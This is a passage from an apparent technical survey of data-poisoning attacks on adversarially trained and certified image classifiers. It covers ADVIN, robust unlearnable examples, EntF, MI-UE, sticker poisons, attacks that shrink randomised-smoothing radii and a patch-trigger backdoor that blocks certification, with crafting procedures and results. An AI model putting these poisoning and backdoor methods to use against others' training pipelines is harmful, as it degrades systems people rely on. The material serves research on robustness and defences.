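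| hypocritical, with averaging | 87.60% | 34.89% | 32.79% |

They conclude that their method is reliably more effective, but the two methods are about equally harmful. The difference under AutoAttack is 0.3 points, with standard deviations over three runs of 0.24 and 0.37, and the rival noise did slightly more damage under FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner loss. This similarity makes sense, because the rival method also computes its noise with what is in effect an adversarially trained crafting model. The clear advantage of hypocritical perturbations is that they took 36 minutes to craft, while the rival noise took more than 22 hours.

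More recent equal-budget attacks mainly aim at clean accuracy. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe EntF, which makes the features of different classes overlap. With all budgets at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 13.31%, which they estimate is as harmful as discarding 83% of the training data. EntF is nearly the reverse of hypocritical perturbation, because it makes the training images less useful for telling classes apart.

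Zhu and colleagues' attack, MI-UE, is more like hypocritical perturbation. It makes the crafting model's features more similar for images of the same class and less similar for images of different classes. The attacker alternates between training the crafting model on the altered images and updating the images with ten PGD steps. Zhu and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks at several training budgets, keeping the poison budget at 8/255. These figures are clean accuracies on CIFAR-10.

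| Poison | Ordinary training | Training budget 4/255 | Training budget 6/255 | Training budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.45% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| robust error-minimising noise | 22.94% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| EntF | 91.96% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

At equal budgets, MI-UE lowered clean accuracy by 14.5 points and EntF lowered it by 9.4, somewhat less than Wen and colleagues reported. Neither result contradicts Tao and colleagues' 2021 theorem, whose guarantee is weak when the adversarial risk on the poisoned data stays high. MI-UE also shows that making the classes in the training set easier to separate does not always raise clean accuracy, although it did in Tao and colleagues' experiments.

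Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how these attacks affect robustness. A network with 70.56% clean accuracy could have a robust accuracy well above or well below the usual 47%. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, robust error-minimising noise appears harmless at a training budget of 8/255, because clean accuracy is almost a point higher than without poison. But Tao and colleagues had found that the same kind of noise cut AutoAttack accuracy by 14 points at that budget. Clean accuracy also reached 85.99% with SEM, another accuracy poison in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, and SEM may well reduce robustness in a way that clean accuracy doesn't show.

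## Can poison push an adversarially trained network's robustness close to zero?

Hypocritical perturbations removed a quarter to a third of an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. ADVIN (adversarially inducing noise) removed nearly all of it on CIFAR-10, but it used a poison budget of 32/255, four times the training budget, and lowered clean accuracy by almost 29 points. When the two budgets are equal, no published attack appears to push robust accuracy close to zero.

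### How ADVIN works

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, by Zhirui Wang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang, starts from the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues, which moves each image towards a wrong class but keeps its true label. The paper's version, ADVIN, is designed to remain effective under adversarial training and has three components.

The first is a robust crafting model. Switching from an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 to an adversarially trained one lowered the victim's robust accuracy from near 50% to about 30%.

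That poison already contained the second ingredient, a fixed wrong class for each true class. Under the default rule, each class moves towards the next one in the list, so every dog picture moves towards "frog". One ablation kept the robust crafting model and compared five rules for choosing the wrong class. Three did not work: choosing at random for each image, choosing the wrong class that the crafting model rated most likely for that image, and choosing the one it rated least likely. The two fixed rules, moving to the next class and swapping neighbouring classes, lowered robust accuracy to between 30% and 35%. The drop of about 20 points therefore needs both ingredients, but the ablations do not show how much each contributes.

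The third ingredient is a crafting model that learns alongside the poison. A pretrained crafting model has learned from clean images, whereas the victim starts from random weights and sees only poisoned ones. To reduce this mismatch, the attacker also starts the crafting model from random weights and alternates between two steps:

$$p_i=\arg\min_{\|p\|\le\varepsilon_p}L(f_\theta(x_i+p),y_i')\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_a}L(f_\theta(x_i+p_i+\delta),y_i')$$

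Here *y*ᵢ′ is the wrong class for image *x*ᵢ, ε*ₚ* is the poison budget and ε*ₐ* is the budget for adversarial training. In the first step, the attacker runs 60 PGD steps on each image to make the crafting model favour the wrong class. In the second, the attacker adversarially trains the crafting model for 30 steps on the poisoned images, labelled with the wrong classes. The attacker stops when the model assigns the wrong class to 99% of the images, usually within five rounds, and releases the poisoned images with their true labels.

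This third change reduced the victim's robust accuracy from 31.4% to 0.6%. Stopping at 90% instead of 99% left it at 8.44%.

### Results

ADVIN's designers poisoned every training image and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255. They compared ADVIN with two older poisons aimed at accuracy, and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

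| Poison | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.14% / 51.71% | 91.43% / 56.88% | 57.52% / 27.18% |
| error-minimising noise | 73.42% / 13.34% | 58.54% / 2.84% | 51.45% / 21.84% |
| adversarial poisoning | 78.83% / 47.89% | 87.52% / 43.49% | 51.21% / 24.81% |
| ADVIN | 56.52% / 0.57% | 63.88% / 0.46% | 46.72% / 11.52% |

The network trained on ADVIN correctly labelled 5,652 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when they were unaltered, but only 57 under attack. On CIFAR-100 the network kept more than two fifths of its robust accuracy, so the poison does not push robustness close to zero on every dataset.

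The poison also worked when the victim's training method or architecture differed from that of the model used to craft the poison. MART, in the table below, is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on images the network misclassifies.

| Victim on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 82.44% → 56.51% | 55.12% → 1.66% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 81.78% → 56.40% | 55.56% → 0.68% |
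| ResNet-34 | 86.21% → 56.13% | 51.64% → 0.54% |
| VGG-11 | 79.05% → 67.34% | 46.60% → 4.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.42% → 57.53% | 51.01% → 0.85% |

Switching to ordinary training would not help the developer, because a ResNet-18 trained that way on CIFAR-10 poisoned with ADVIN reached only 13.12% clean accuracy. On photographs of ten people from a face collection, ADVIN cut an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 81.34% to 40.82% and its robust accuracy from 43.81% to 22.69%, both by about half.

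To the developer, training would appear to succeed. Robust accuracy on the poisoned training images rose above 95%, compared with about 70% when the network trained on clean data, which would look suspiciously high to anyone who knows the usual figure. Testing on trusted clean images would reveal the problem without attacking the network, because 57% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is far below normal.

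The ADVIN results come from the last pass of training, so they may exaggerate the harm. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* warns that adversarial training on poisoned data can overfit badly in its later stages. A developer with clean validation images could avoid this by stopping training when accuracy on those images peaks.

### Does the wrong class matter?

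The ADVIN paper explains its attack much as Fowl and colleagues explained theirs, except that the misleading features are robust. This explanation is plausible when the crafting model was trained on clean, correctly labelled images, but it fits the final version of the attack poorly.

In the final version of ADVIN, the crafting model starts from random weights and is trained only on the wrong labels. When dog pictures are labelled "frog", the model learns "frog" only from dogs, so noise that moves a dog picture towards "frog" strengthens what the model has just learned from dogs. Each true class has its own substitute, so restoring the original class names would not change the calculation. This version is therefore close to error-minimising noise computed with an adversarially trained crafting model, and any effect from the choice of wrong class should be due to chance.

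Some of the designers' results support this reading. When they replaced the crafting model's adversarial training with ordinary training, the victim still lost about 46 points of robust accuracy and 16 points of clean accuracy. This left it with roughly 6% robust and 69% clean accuracy, not far from the 13% and 73% for error-minimising noise. A robust crafting model, which was essential in the earlier ablation, therefore lowered robust accuracy by only about 5 more points once the crafting model learned alongside the poison.

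The victim's mistakes do not closely follow the wrong classes that the poisoning rules assign, either. Under attack, the network trained on clean data labelled 12% of ship pictures "airplane". After poisoning, this rose to 53% with the next-class rule and 54% with the neighbour-swapping rule, although neither rule pairs ships with airplanes.

### What the larger poison budget does

Much of ADVIN's effect comes from its larger noise budget. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, error-minimising noise hardly changed robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, but at 32/255 it removed most of that accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on SVHN. The ADVIN paper says the larger budget alone causes only about a 10% drop. That roughly matches the fall in clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell much more.

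A budget of 32/255 lets the attacker raise a pixel's value from 120 to 152. Adversarial training at 8/255 then covers values from 144 to 160. This range excludes the original value, so Tao and colleagues' 2021 guarantee for clean accuracy does not apply.

The toy model of one strong and 300 weak features illustrates what a poisoner can do with the extra budget. The training and test budgets are each 0.2 and the poison budget is 0.8, the same ratio as in ADVIN.

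- If the attacker shifts every feature *against* the label, the strong mean falls from 1 to 0.2 and each weak mean from 0.1 to −0.7. Adversarial training takes 0.2 off the size of each, which leaves 0 and −0.5. The classifier ignores the strong feature, reads every weak one backwards and gets almost every clean example wrong.
- If the attacker shifts every feature *towards* the label, the means become 1.8 and 0.9, and adversarial training leaves 1.6 and 0.7. The classifier now relies heavily on the weak features. It is almost always right on clean data and almost always wrong after a change of 0.2.

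At equal budgets, the first kind of poison was harmless in this model. It starts to work only when the shift exceeds 0.3, because a reversed weak feature is then strong enough to survive adversarial training. ADVIN's result lies between the two cases, with 57% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

At 32/255, the noise can change each pixel value by up to an eighth of the full brightness range, which is much easier to see than the usual 3%. The designers argue that the images still show their original content, and the labels remain correct. Restricting the noise to a 16 × 16 square, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, still left only 0.76% robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy further, to 44.16%. ADVIN becomes much weaker when part of the training set is clean or the developer trains with a larger perturbation budget.

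### Robust unlearnable examples

The noise in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* needs a smaller advantage over the training budget. Its attacker solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \min_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon_p}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon_a}L(f_\theta(x_i+p_i+\delta_i),y_i)$$

In order from the right, the attacker finds the change δᵢ that adversarial training would use to raise the loss, chooses the poison *p*ᵢ that keeps the loss low despite that change, and updates the crafting model on the result. If the poison budget ε*ₚ* is no larger than ε*ₐ*, the inner step can always choose δᵢ = −*p*ᵢ and restore the original image. The loss then cannot fall below its value on the clean image, so ε*ₚ* has to be larger than ε*ₐ*. The researchers recommend a poison budget about twice the ε*ₐ* used for crafting, for example ε*ₚ* = 8/255 with ε*ₐ* = 4/255.

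The attacker also averages the calculation over random crops and flips, because developers usually apply these during training. For noise crafted with ε*ₐ* = 2/255, clean accuracy after adversarial training at 2/255 was 91.69% without the averaging, almost the same as with no poison. Averaging lowered it to 25.41%.

The next table shows a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several training budgets. Both poisons have a budget of 8/255, and the robust noise is crafted with ε*ₐ* = 4/255.

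| Training budget | No poison | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

When the researchers doubled the poison budget to 16/255 and trained at 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 84.79% to 36.37%. That is well below the 56.52% that ADVIN left at the same training budget with twice the poison budget. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 53.12% to 26.64%.

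The noise transferred to most other architectures but not to DenseNet-121. With a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, the poison lowered DenseNet-121's clean accuracy only from 83.27% to 81.48%. The researchers suggest that the architecture's weaker performance under adversarial training may partly explain this.

These experiments measured only clean accuracy. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* tested the same noise for robustness and found that its effect changes with the training budget. With a training budget of 4/255, the noise lowered clean accuracy by 37 points and robust accuracy by 35. At 8/255, equal to the poison budget, it raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.6, in line with Tao and colleagues' results at equal budgets. A likely reason is that training at 4/255 cancels less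 of the poison's strength, so the network relies too much on patterns that are weaker in clean images.

On CIFAR-100, the noise did little at equal budgets. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.4.

### Entangled features

Wen and colleagues designed the entangled-features attack, EntF, to work when the poison and training budgets are equal. The attacker uses the crafting model's internal description of each image, a list of numbers that the model's last layer turns into class scores. The attacker averages these descriptions within each class to get the class's centroid. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the attack. EntF-push moves each image's description away from its own class's centroid, and EntF-pull moves it towards the centroid of the nearest other class.

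Both versions make the classes overlap, so the attacker does not have to mislead the network with a false pattern that adversarial training might remove. The crafting model again needs some robustness. The code released by Wen, Zhao and colleagues trains it at 4/255 before crafting poison at 8/255.

Wen and colleagues report that the resulting loss of clean accuracy is seven times what earlier methods achieved with equal budgets. They also show that a single hybrid attack can poison both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, which helps an attacker who does not know how the victim will train.

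### A visible sticker

*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* proposes a different way around adversarial training. The attacker covers 3% of each image, or about 31 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, with a square in the upper left corner whose pixels can take any value. Adversarial training at 8/255 can shift each pixel by at most that amount, which is too little to erase the square.

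The attacker makes the stickers by alternating between adjusting them to lower the training loss and training the crafting model normally. This takes about half an hour, compared with 32.4 hours for robust error-minimising noise on the same equipment. The stickers are easy to see, but their designers intend them partly as a notice that the owner forbids collecting the image.

At a training budget of 8/255, the stickers lowered clean accuracy from 81.45% to 63.69% and robust accuracy from 50.47% to 38.39%. Of the images that the poisoned network labelled correctly without an attack, it still labelled about 60% correctly under attack, compared with 62% for the network trained on clean data. The stickers therefore made the classifier less accurate overall but made its correct answers only slightly easier to overturn.

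### How the attacks compare

The table covers adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with every training image poisoned. In each row, the test budget equals the training budget. The last column gives robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. The figures for EntF and MI-UE come from the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. Some entries are dashes because research on unlearnable data mostly judges a poison by clean accuracy.

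| Attack | Poison budget | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.14% → 56.52% | 51.71% → 0.57% | 61% → 1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.14% → 73.42% | 51.71% → 13.34% | 61% → 18% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 16/255 | 8/255 | 84.79% → 36.37% | – | – |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 8/255 | 4/255 | 88.78% → 51.42% | 67.22% → 31.93% | 76% → 62% |
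| Robust error-minimising noise | 8/255 | 8/255 | 81.45% → 83.68% | 50.47% → 37.92% | 62% → 45% |
| Sticker | 3% of pixels, any value | 4/255 | 88.78% → 70.30% | 67.22% → 50.58% | 76% → 72% |
| Sticker | 3% of pixels, any value | 8/255 | 81.45% → 63.69% | 50.47% → 38.39% | 62% → 60% |
| EntF | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.10% → 75.72% | – | – |
| MI-UE | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.10% → 70.56% | – | – |

The rows with stickers and the two rows with robust error-minimising noise at 8/255 use the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which favours the victim, while ADVIN's row uses accuracy after the last pass, which favours the attacker. This probably explains some of the gap between their results, but the poison budgets also differ by a factor of four, and nobody appears to have run ADVIN at 8/255 under the same conditions.

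Among attacks with equal budgets of 8/255, MI-UE, published in March 2026, now reduces clean accuracy the most. The lowest robust accuracy under AutoAttack is still roughly 33%, which Tao and colleagues measured in 2022 for both hypocritical perturbations and robust error-minimising noise. The effects of MI-UE and EntF on clean accuracy don't rule out lower robust accuracy.

Other recent attacks do less against adversarial training, or are hard to compare. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes noise that an attacker can craft in about 41 seconds with only a linear classifier. The noise lowered clean accuracy by 10 points at a training budget of 2/255, but by only 1.3 points at 8/255, from 80.59% to 79.25%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training and describes this as 21.5% below training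 on the original examples. That implies a baseline of about 96%, which is typical of ordinary training, so the drop probably reflects both the poison and the accuracy that adversarial training loses even on clean data.

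## Can poison weaken robustness that comes with a mathematical guarantee?

A certified classifier comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label it gives to a particular image, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Poison cannot make a valid proof false, but it can shrink the region the proof covers. Mehra and colleagues cut the average size of this region by 89% for one class of CIFAR-10, although their poison also made the classifier fail on most images of that class.

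### How randomised smoothing certifies a label

The method they attacked is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm mathematical footing. It starts from any classifier *f*, called the base classifier. To label an image *x*, the developer makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, runs *f* on all of them and takes the most common answer. This procedure defines a new, smoothed classifier *g*:

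$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p*_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same label to every image closer to *x* than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution function. This *r* is the certified radius. It limits the overall length of a change, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, and not the largest change to any one value as a budget of 8/255 does.

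When σ = 0.25, if 90% of the noisy copies get the winning label and 10% get the runner-up, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. An attacker limited to changes of that size could shift one pixel value by 82 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 steps each. With a split of 60% to 40%, the label is the same but the radius is only about 0.06.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. With two labels, moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all base classifiers that give the winning label to a share *p*_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most votes after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its winning share falls to

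$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the share falls from 90% to about 68% when the image moves by 0.2, and to exactly half when it moves by 0.32. Any other base classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as many votes. The argument assumes nothing about *f* or its training, so it also applies to a base classifier trained on poisoned data.

Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on *p*_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Each CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the method cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

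The base classifier must recognise images through heavy noise, which ordinary training does not teach it to do. Developers therefore use noise-augmented training, SmoothAdv or MACER, the three methods that withstood Mehra and colleagues' ordinary poison aimed at accuracy. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced MACER.

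### The average certified radius

A common summary of a smoothed classifier's robustness is its average certified radius, or ACR:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} r(x)\,\mathbf 1[g(x)=y]$$

The last factor is 1 if the classifier's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A misclassified image therefore counts as a radius of zero, however robust the wrong prediction is. The average can fall because the classifier makes more errors or because the radii around its correct predictions shrink.

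Easy images weigh heavily in this average because, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, the radius grows fastest when nearly all the votes already agree. At σ = 0.25, raising *p*_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.19 to the radius, roughly as much as raising it from a half to just over three quarters. They also prove that a classifier that always gives the same label can reach an arbitrarily large average if the developer samples enough noisy copies. They recommend that researchers stop using the ACR and report the distribution of *p*_A over the test images instead.

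Their criticism concerns comparisons between training methods, but it also affects how to interpret an attack's results. A poison that only lowered the vote on easy images from 99.9% to 99% would reduce their radii by 0.19. That is a real loss of guaranteed distance, but the classifier's answers would change very little.

### How the attack lowers the radius

Mehra and colleagues choose one target class and alter its training images, leaving the labels correct and the other classes untouched. As in other poisoning problems, there are two levels. The attacker looks for changes *p*ᵢ to the target images that solve

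$$\min_{\|p_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} r(x,y;\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta;p)$$

*V* is a set of clean images of the target class that the attacker sets aside, and *L*ᵣₒᵦ is the loss of the robust training method, computed on the whole training set, including the poison. In the first half, the attacker looks for poison that gives the victim the smallest possible radius on clean target images. The second half represents the victim's training for certified robustness, done in good faith.

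To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the radius responds to a tiny change in a training image, and a count of votes doesn't show this. Suppose three noisy copies of a ship image get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for "ship", and a copy counts as a vote for "ship" when its probability is above one half. "Ship" gets two votes. If the 0.6 drops to 0.55, the count is still two, so the gradient is zero.

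The attack uses soft smoothing, which Zhai and colleagues devised for training. It averages the probabilities instead of counting votes. In the example, the average falls from 0.633 to 0.617 after the change. Using such averages in place of *p*_A and *p*_B in the radius formula gives a radius with a useful gradient. MACER follows this gradient to increase the radius, and the poisoner follows it in the opposite direction to reduce it.

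The attacker also has to account for the victim's training. If training has converged, the effect of the poison on the radius is

$$\frac{dr}{dp}=-\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{rob}}}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{rob}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial p}$$

Read from the right, the three factors describe how a change in the poison alters the gradient of the training loss, how far the weights move in response, and how that movement changes the radius. The matrix in the middle has a row and a column for every weight, far too many to invert, so Mehra and colleagues use an algorithm called ApproxGrad to approximate the product. The attack then repeats a cycle:

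1. Train the crafting model for some steps on the current poisoned set, using the robust method that the victim is expected to use.
2. Estimate the soft radius on the clean images in *V*, and its gradient with respect to the poison.
3. Change each poisoned image to lower the radius, staying within the poison budget.

The victim trains a network from scratch on the result. Akshay Mehra, the lead author, told the technology website TechTalks in 2021 that the attacker is assumed to know the victim's architecture and training method, but not the weights.

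### Why moving one class's points works

Mehra and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier in one dimension. This case is convenient because smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, as Cohen and colleagues showed. When the attacker moves the training points of one class, the boundary moves while the clean test points stay where they were.

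In a simple example, a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the average positions of the two classes. The target class is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so its average is 1, and the other class's average is −1. Training on clean data puts the boundary at 0, so the target class has an average radius of 1.

| Shift of the target's training points, away from the other class | Boundary | Target accuracy | Average certified radius | Mean radius of correct points |
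|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.245 | 0.35 |

The first shift moves the boundary toward the target class, which reduces the radius of every target point without causing errors. The second continues the same process and moves the boundary past the nearest target points, which the classifier then mislabels. Radii in the other class grow by as much as those in the target class shrink, because the boundary moves away from the other class.

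If the attacker can shift only half of the target class, the class average and the boundary move half as far. A shift of 1.6 applied to half the points does as much harm here as a shift of 0.8 applied to all of them. Mehra and colleagues' corollary for this kind of partial poisoning covers only large shifts.

A deep network's boundary can bend, so the example doesn't predict how much damage a given poison will do to it. But the example does suggest that the size of the allowed change relative to the radius matters. On CIFAR-10, Mehra and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.03, the same limit as in their accuracy poison. Changing all 3,072 values by that much produces a total change of length 1.66, more than three times the target class's average radius before poisoning.

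### Results for ships and other targets

For CIFAR-10, Mehra and colleagues made "ship" the target class. They trained networks on clean and poisoned data with noise augmentation at σ = 0.25, then certified clean test images of ships. Certified accuracy here means the share of ships that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining.

| Ships, σ = 0.25 | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
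|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.521 | 0.059 |
| Certified accuracy | 85.76% | 26.84% |
| Mean radius of correctly labelled ships | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. If an attacker spread a change of length 0.521 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value would move by about 2.4 brightness steps. A change of length 0.059 would move each value by about a quarter of a step.

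The attack also worked on MNIST and against SmoothAdv and MACER, considerably reducing the average radius of the target class in each case. The abstract gives a general reduction of more than 30%, so the drop for ships at σ = 0.25 is one of the larger ones. As a control, Mehra and colleagues watermarked the target images with faint overlays of other pictures. This did less harm than the optimised poison, so distorting the target images does not fully explain the poison's effect.

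The attack can also work when the attacker guesses the victim's training method wrongly. Poison computed against noise-augmented training still worked on networks trained with SmoothAdv or MACER. It also transferred between architectures, and Mehra told TechTalks that poison crafted with moderately deep networks works well against much deeper ones. This matters because the two-level optimisation takes a lot of computation. The researchers used small convolutional networks and left ImageNet for future work.

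### How much of the drop is lost accuracy?

Zhai and colleagues divide the failures of a certified classifier into images it mislabels and images it labels correctly but with too small a radius. Both occur in the ship results. If the poison had reduced only accuracy, leaving the mean radius of correctly labelled ships at 0.61, the overall average would have fallen from 0.521 to about 0.16. If it had reduced only that mean radius, the average would have fallen to about 0.19. The two effects are about equally large, and together they lower the average to 0.059.

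The radii may have shrunk more than these figures show, because the ships that the poisoned network still gets right are probably the easier ones, which would have had above-average radii before the poisoning. A radius of 0.61 means that about 99% of the noisy copies are labelled "ship", and a radius of 0.22 means that about 81% are.

Still, this poison is much easier to detect than hypocritical perturbations, which *raise* clean accuracy. Overall accuracy would drop by only about six percentage points if the other classes were unaffected, but a developer who checked accuracy for each class on trusted images would see that the classifier fails on nearly three quarters of ships.

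### Certificates for wrong labels

A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same under small changes to the input, but that label may be wrong. If a smoothed classifier labels a particular ship an airplane on 90% of noisy copies, the wrong label would have a certified radius of 0.32. Researchers can count this as a failure because they know the true label, but a deployed system would have only the label "airplane" and a fairly large radius.

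Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, produced such certificates on a large scale, although their main aim was to make certification fail. They attacked a different kind of certifier, which computes upper and lower bounds on each class score without random noise. If the lower bound for the chosen class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, no permitted change to the input can alter the label.

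They use a crude poison, adding 1% extra images to the training set, each with a white 4 × 4 patch in the corner and a random label. The network cannot learn a stable answer for images with the patch, so its class scores for them stay close together and the bounds on those scores overlap. Images without the patch are unaffected. To stop the system from certifying an image, the attacker later adds the patch to it. This makes the attack a backdoor, whereas the poison for ships needs no trigger.

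The next table gives results for MNIST networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which optimises the bounds during training. Each row is a separate network, certified against changes to each pixel up to the stated limit. The percentages include every label that the certifier can guarantee will not change within that limit, whether or not the label is correct.

| Limit per pixel | Certified, ordinary images | Certified, images with the patch |
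|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| 0.03 | 96.3% | 45.9% |
| 0.04 | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |

The attack works as intended up to a limit of 0.03. At the two largest limits the certificates return, but the five networks averaged only 8.8% accuracy on images with the patch. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that training for such wide margins leads the network to output an arbitrary label that is hard to change. Someone who monitored only the share of certified answers would notice nothing unusual at 0.05.

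On German traffic signs, the same poison reduced the share of patched images that were certified from 83.0% to 40.8% at a limit of 0.005, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. A system that abstains when it has no certificate must hand the decision to something else, often a person. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store whose human reviewers receive far more software than they can check.

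They also showed more clearly than the ship experiment that a network can lose certified robustness without losing accuracy, though they needed control of the training process to do it. By adding their own terms to the loss function, they trained an MNIST network that labelled 98.6% of patched images correctly but could certify none of them at 0.05. It is harder to say whether poisoned data alone can produce this result, because the attacker then cannot change the victim's loss function.

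Existing backdoor defences gave little protection. Neural Cleanse and Trojan Network Detection found nothing, as might be expected with random labels, because they look for signs that a trigger pushes images towards one particular class. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer of an ordinarily trained network raised the certified share of patched images from 15.6% to 38.0%, far below the 90.8% for unpatched images.

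### Certificates against poisoning itself

All of these certificates cover changes to the test image after the classifier has been trained. Another kind covers changes to the *training set*, proving that no permitted change would have altered the classifier's label for a given test image. *RAB* (2020) adapts randomised smoothing to certify against backdoors, smoothing over classifiers as well as test images. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) cleans the training images with a denoising model and certifies against poison meant to make the classifier mislabel a particular test image. After this cleaning, seven such attacks succeeded in at most 16% of cases.

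*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) and *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz et al., 2025) instead bound the training process, computing guarantees that cover every model that permitted changes to the data could produce. The bounds are often loose, so these methods may fail to certify a prediction that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this looseness for standard training procedures, so it certifies a prediction if and only if it is safe.

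A guarantee about labels on unaltered test images would not rule out the attack on certified radii, because a poisoned classifier can keep every label and still have smaller certified radii. *FullCert* (2024) bounds the effect of changes to the training data, then combines those bounds with bounds on changes to the test image, so its certificate holds even if an attacker alters both.

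## Do mislabelled and low-quality data harm robustness without a designed attack?

The attacks described so far all need someone to design changes to the training images, but wrong labels and ambiguous pictures can also weaken a classifier. Even standard research datasets contain both. In experiments, random wrong labels made ordinarily trained networks considerably more fragile, while real human labelling mistakes did less harm. Ambiguous examples reduced the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by no more than a percentage point or two.

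### How a wrong label endangers its neighbours

A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new images. Researchers call this benign overfitting. For example, a classifier could be wrong only on the mislabelled training images themselves. A new image almost never matches one of these exactly, so clean accuracy is 100%. But an attacker can alter a very similar image until it does match, and the classifier then gets it wrong.

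Suppose an image had only two pixel values, so that every image is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the data were spread evenly across that square. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.05, a mislabelled point endangers every image in a smaller square centred on it, with sides of 0.1 and 1% of the area. With *k* mislabelled points at random positions, the expected share of the area in danger is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, ignoring the edges of the full square and the boundary between the classes.

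| Training points | Wrong labels, at a rate of 1% | Share of the area in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |

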